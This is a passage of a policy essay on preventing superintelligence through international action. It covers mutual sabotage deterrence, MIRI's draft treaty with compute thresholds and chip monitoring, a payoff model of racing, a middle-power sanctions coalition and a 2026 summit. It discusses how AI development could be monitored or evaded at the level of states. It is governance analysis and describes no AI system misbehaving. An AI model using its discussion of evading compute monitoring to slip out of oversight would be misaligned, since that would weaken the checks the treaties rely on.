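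Middle powers could help more with detection than with sabotage. Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies know who buys their chip-making equipment and memory chips, so their governments could help track where new compute is going. Few middle powers could credibly threaten a superpower's data centres, and the best hacking tools are American models that Washington could withdraw. Having more saboteurs would also increase the risk of a mistaken attack. If five states each had an independent 5 per cent annual risk of making one, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be 23 per cent a year.

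A middle power could still benefit from a standoff it took no part in. If MAIM worked, neither superpower would get sole control of superintelligence, and other countries would face only the milder problem of depending on existing AI.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

States would have less reason to sabotage each other's projects if they could all stop and check that the others had stopped too. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

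The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of superintelligence, has drafted such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, which could take decades. The treaty would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model.

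| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about four times the limit. MIRI's *Summary* estimates that about 30 models had used more than ten times the limit by 2025. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones at that scale.

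The treaty would require anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to move their chips to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform roughly 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would take about four years to reach the treaty's computing limit. A secret project would therefore need many more chips than the treaty lets people keep unmonitored.

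Better algorithms could make these limits ineffective. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, a model trained at the limit three years from now would match one that used 27 times as much compute today. The draft also restricts research that would make training much more efficient, and lets a technical body revise the thresholds. Ideas are harder to monitor than chips, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Rendall and colleagues expect that superintelligence will eventually be possible to build on widely available hardware. If so, the treaty would delay superintelligence but could not prevent it forever.

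Both the United States and China would have to pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Whether the superpowers would agree

Katzke and Futerman think each superpower would prefer to stop if it trusted the other to stop, as in the Trust world that Roussel and colleagues describe. They illustrate this with a simple game, in which one state's payoffs are:

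| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the state's expected payoff is 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p) if it races. Holding back is better if p is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still make an agreement work.

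The threshold is low because a state that holds back alone gets a payoff of 0, only slightly worse than the 1 it gets in a race. But Katzke and Futerman also assume that a state considers being at a rival's mercy one of the worst possible outcomes. If holding back alone were worth −20, the state would need to be 72 per cent sure that its rival would hold back too, and inspections would have to be much better.

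Inspectors must also be able to confirm that a state is complying without learning its military secrets. Research on arms control suggests that this is easiest when a weapon is clearly different from civilian technology and is not in everyday economic or military use. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions, since it would need the largest data centres. But today's frontier labs sell the same models that they use to develop better ones, so the distinction is less clear than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would check whether chips were training a new model or running an old one.

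The draft would protect middle powers from a superintelligent rival but give them little control. The United States and China would initially be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide unanimously. The council could later admit states with particular leverage over AI development, so the Netherlands would have a good claim. A coalition that had spent $500 billion on a frontier lab would have to stop training frontier models there. Any member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but the others could use that time to make sure it kept no capacity to pursue superintelligence.

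Under the treaty, members could launch cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence if sanctions and other measures failed. Scher and colleagues admit other drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI, the end of the American lead and some new routes to authoritarian rule. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has a milder plan, in which the United States and China would agree on a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would keep working towards superintelligence, but over perhaps a decade instead of a year. This would be easier to accept because nobody would have to give up superintelligence, but inspectors would have to measure how fast companies were advancing as well as whether they had crossed a fixed limit.

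### How middle powers might force an agreement

The researchers who described the Vassal's Wager have designed a way for middle powers to begin without the superpowers. Their agreement aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence by pushing states into a system of verification like the one MIRI proposes. It would work in five steps:

1. Countries sign, but the agreement takes effect only when its members have at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of the world's population. This spares early signatories a confrontation they could not win.
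2. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and imports of AI services from them.
3. If a state continues dangerous research outside the system, members respond together. They tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement ties each measure to a red line in advance.
4. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.
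5. As the coalition grows, staying outside becomes more expensive. One superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, so eventually both might prefer to be members.

America's rich allies could meet the GDP condition but not the population one. The European Union and Japan have about a fifth of world GDP but 7 per cent of the world's people, and adding Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia raises the population share to about 9 per cent. The coalition would need India, or a group such as Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh. Poorer countries may be reluctant to give up technology that could make them richer, and India signed the San Francisco Declaration with Washington in November.

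Members might also defect. The coalition would share the harm from American retaliation, but Washington could deal with its members one at a time, offering one lower tariffs and threatening another with the loss of military support. The plan's designers suggest heavy penalties for leaving, but they think the coalition would need governments that truly feared superintelligence. A government that expected even a safe American superintelligence to end its independence would be much harder to buy off than one that had joined to get a better trade deal.

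The trade restrictions would also affect the superpowers unequally. ASML already cannot sell its most advanced machines to China, so a ban on exporting them would mainly hurt the factories that supply American labs. Washington would probably see the coalition as helping Beijing, and a smaller American lead might make the race more dangerous before it made anyone stop. The coalition would have to impose comparable losses on China, for example by withholding the older chip-making equipment it still imports.

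Time is an even bigger problem, because sanctions deter less the closer superintelligence is. Suppose a superpower values victory at 100, thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of winning and loses 8 a year to sanctions. If superintelligence is ten years away, it will lose 80, twice its expected gain of 40, so it stops. If superintelligence is three years away, it will lose only 24, so it carries on. Critics of the plan expect leaders to accept enormous economic losses if they think superintelligence is two to five years away, and many heads of frontier labs already think it is.

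The designers accept this objection, which is why they include the right of self-defence. They also hope that economic pressure would slow the superpowers long enough for middle powers to build up a military deterrent. But the coalition's final threat would then be to attack a nuclear-armed state, when few of its own members, if any, had nuclear weapons. The plan is much more attractive if countries adopt it early, when sanctions alone might work, but the danger also looks least real to them then.

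### What the November 2026 summit agreed

Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but they did not adopt any limits on AI. The text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI. Its four points cover reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, state officials' immunity from international courts, and nuclear risks.

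AI came up only in the leaders' remarks. Trump said that he and Xi agreed that AI guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Putin offered to strengthen international cooperation on AI governance. Xi called for ways to communicate in a crisis and urged the three countries not to challenge each other's red lines. A MAIM arrangement would need both, but Xi was speaking about relations in general.

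Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin* (Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani, 2026) found more symbolism than substance in the results and noted that the declaration did not address Taiwan.

Trump and Xi had taken a more concrete step in September by agreeing to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, CBS News reported. The second stage of MIRI's suggested path to a treaty includes secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials. In the first stage, the two countries would promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but the Shenzhen declaration contains no such promise. To complete that path, they would still have to disclose major training runs to each other, jointly test inspection methods and negotiate binding limits.

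The three leaders did promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date. Their officials could use it to discuss AI that might find or disable nuclear forces, since fear of such AI is one of the most likely reasons for a preventive strike. They wouldn't first have to agree on whether to stop building superintelligence.
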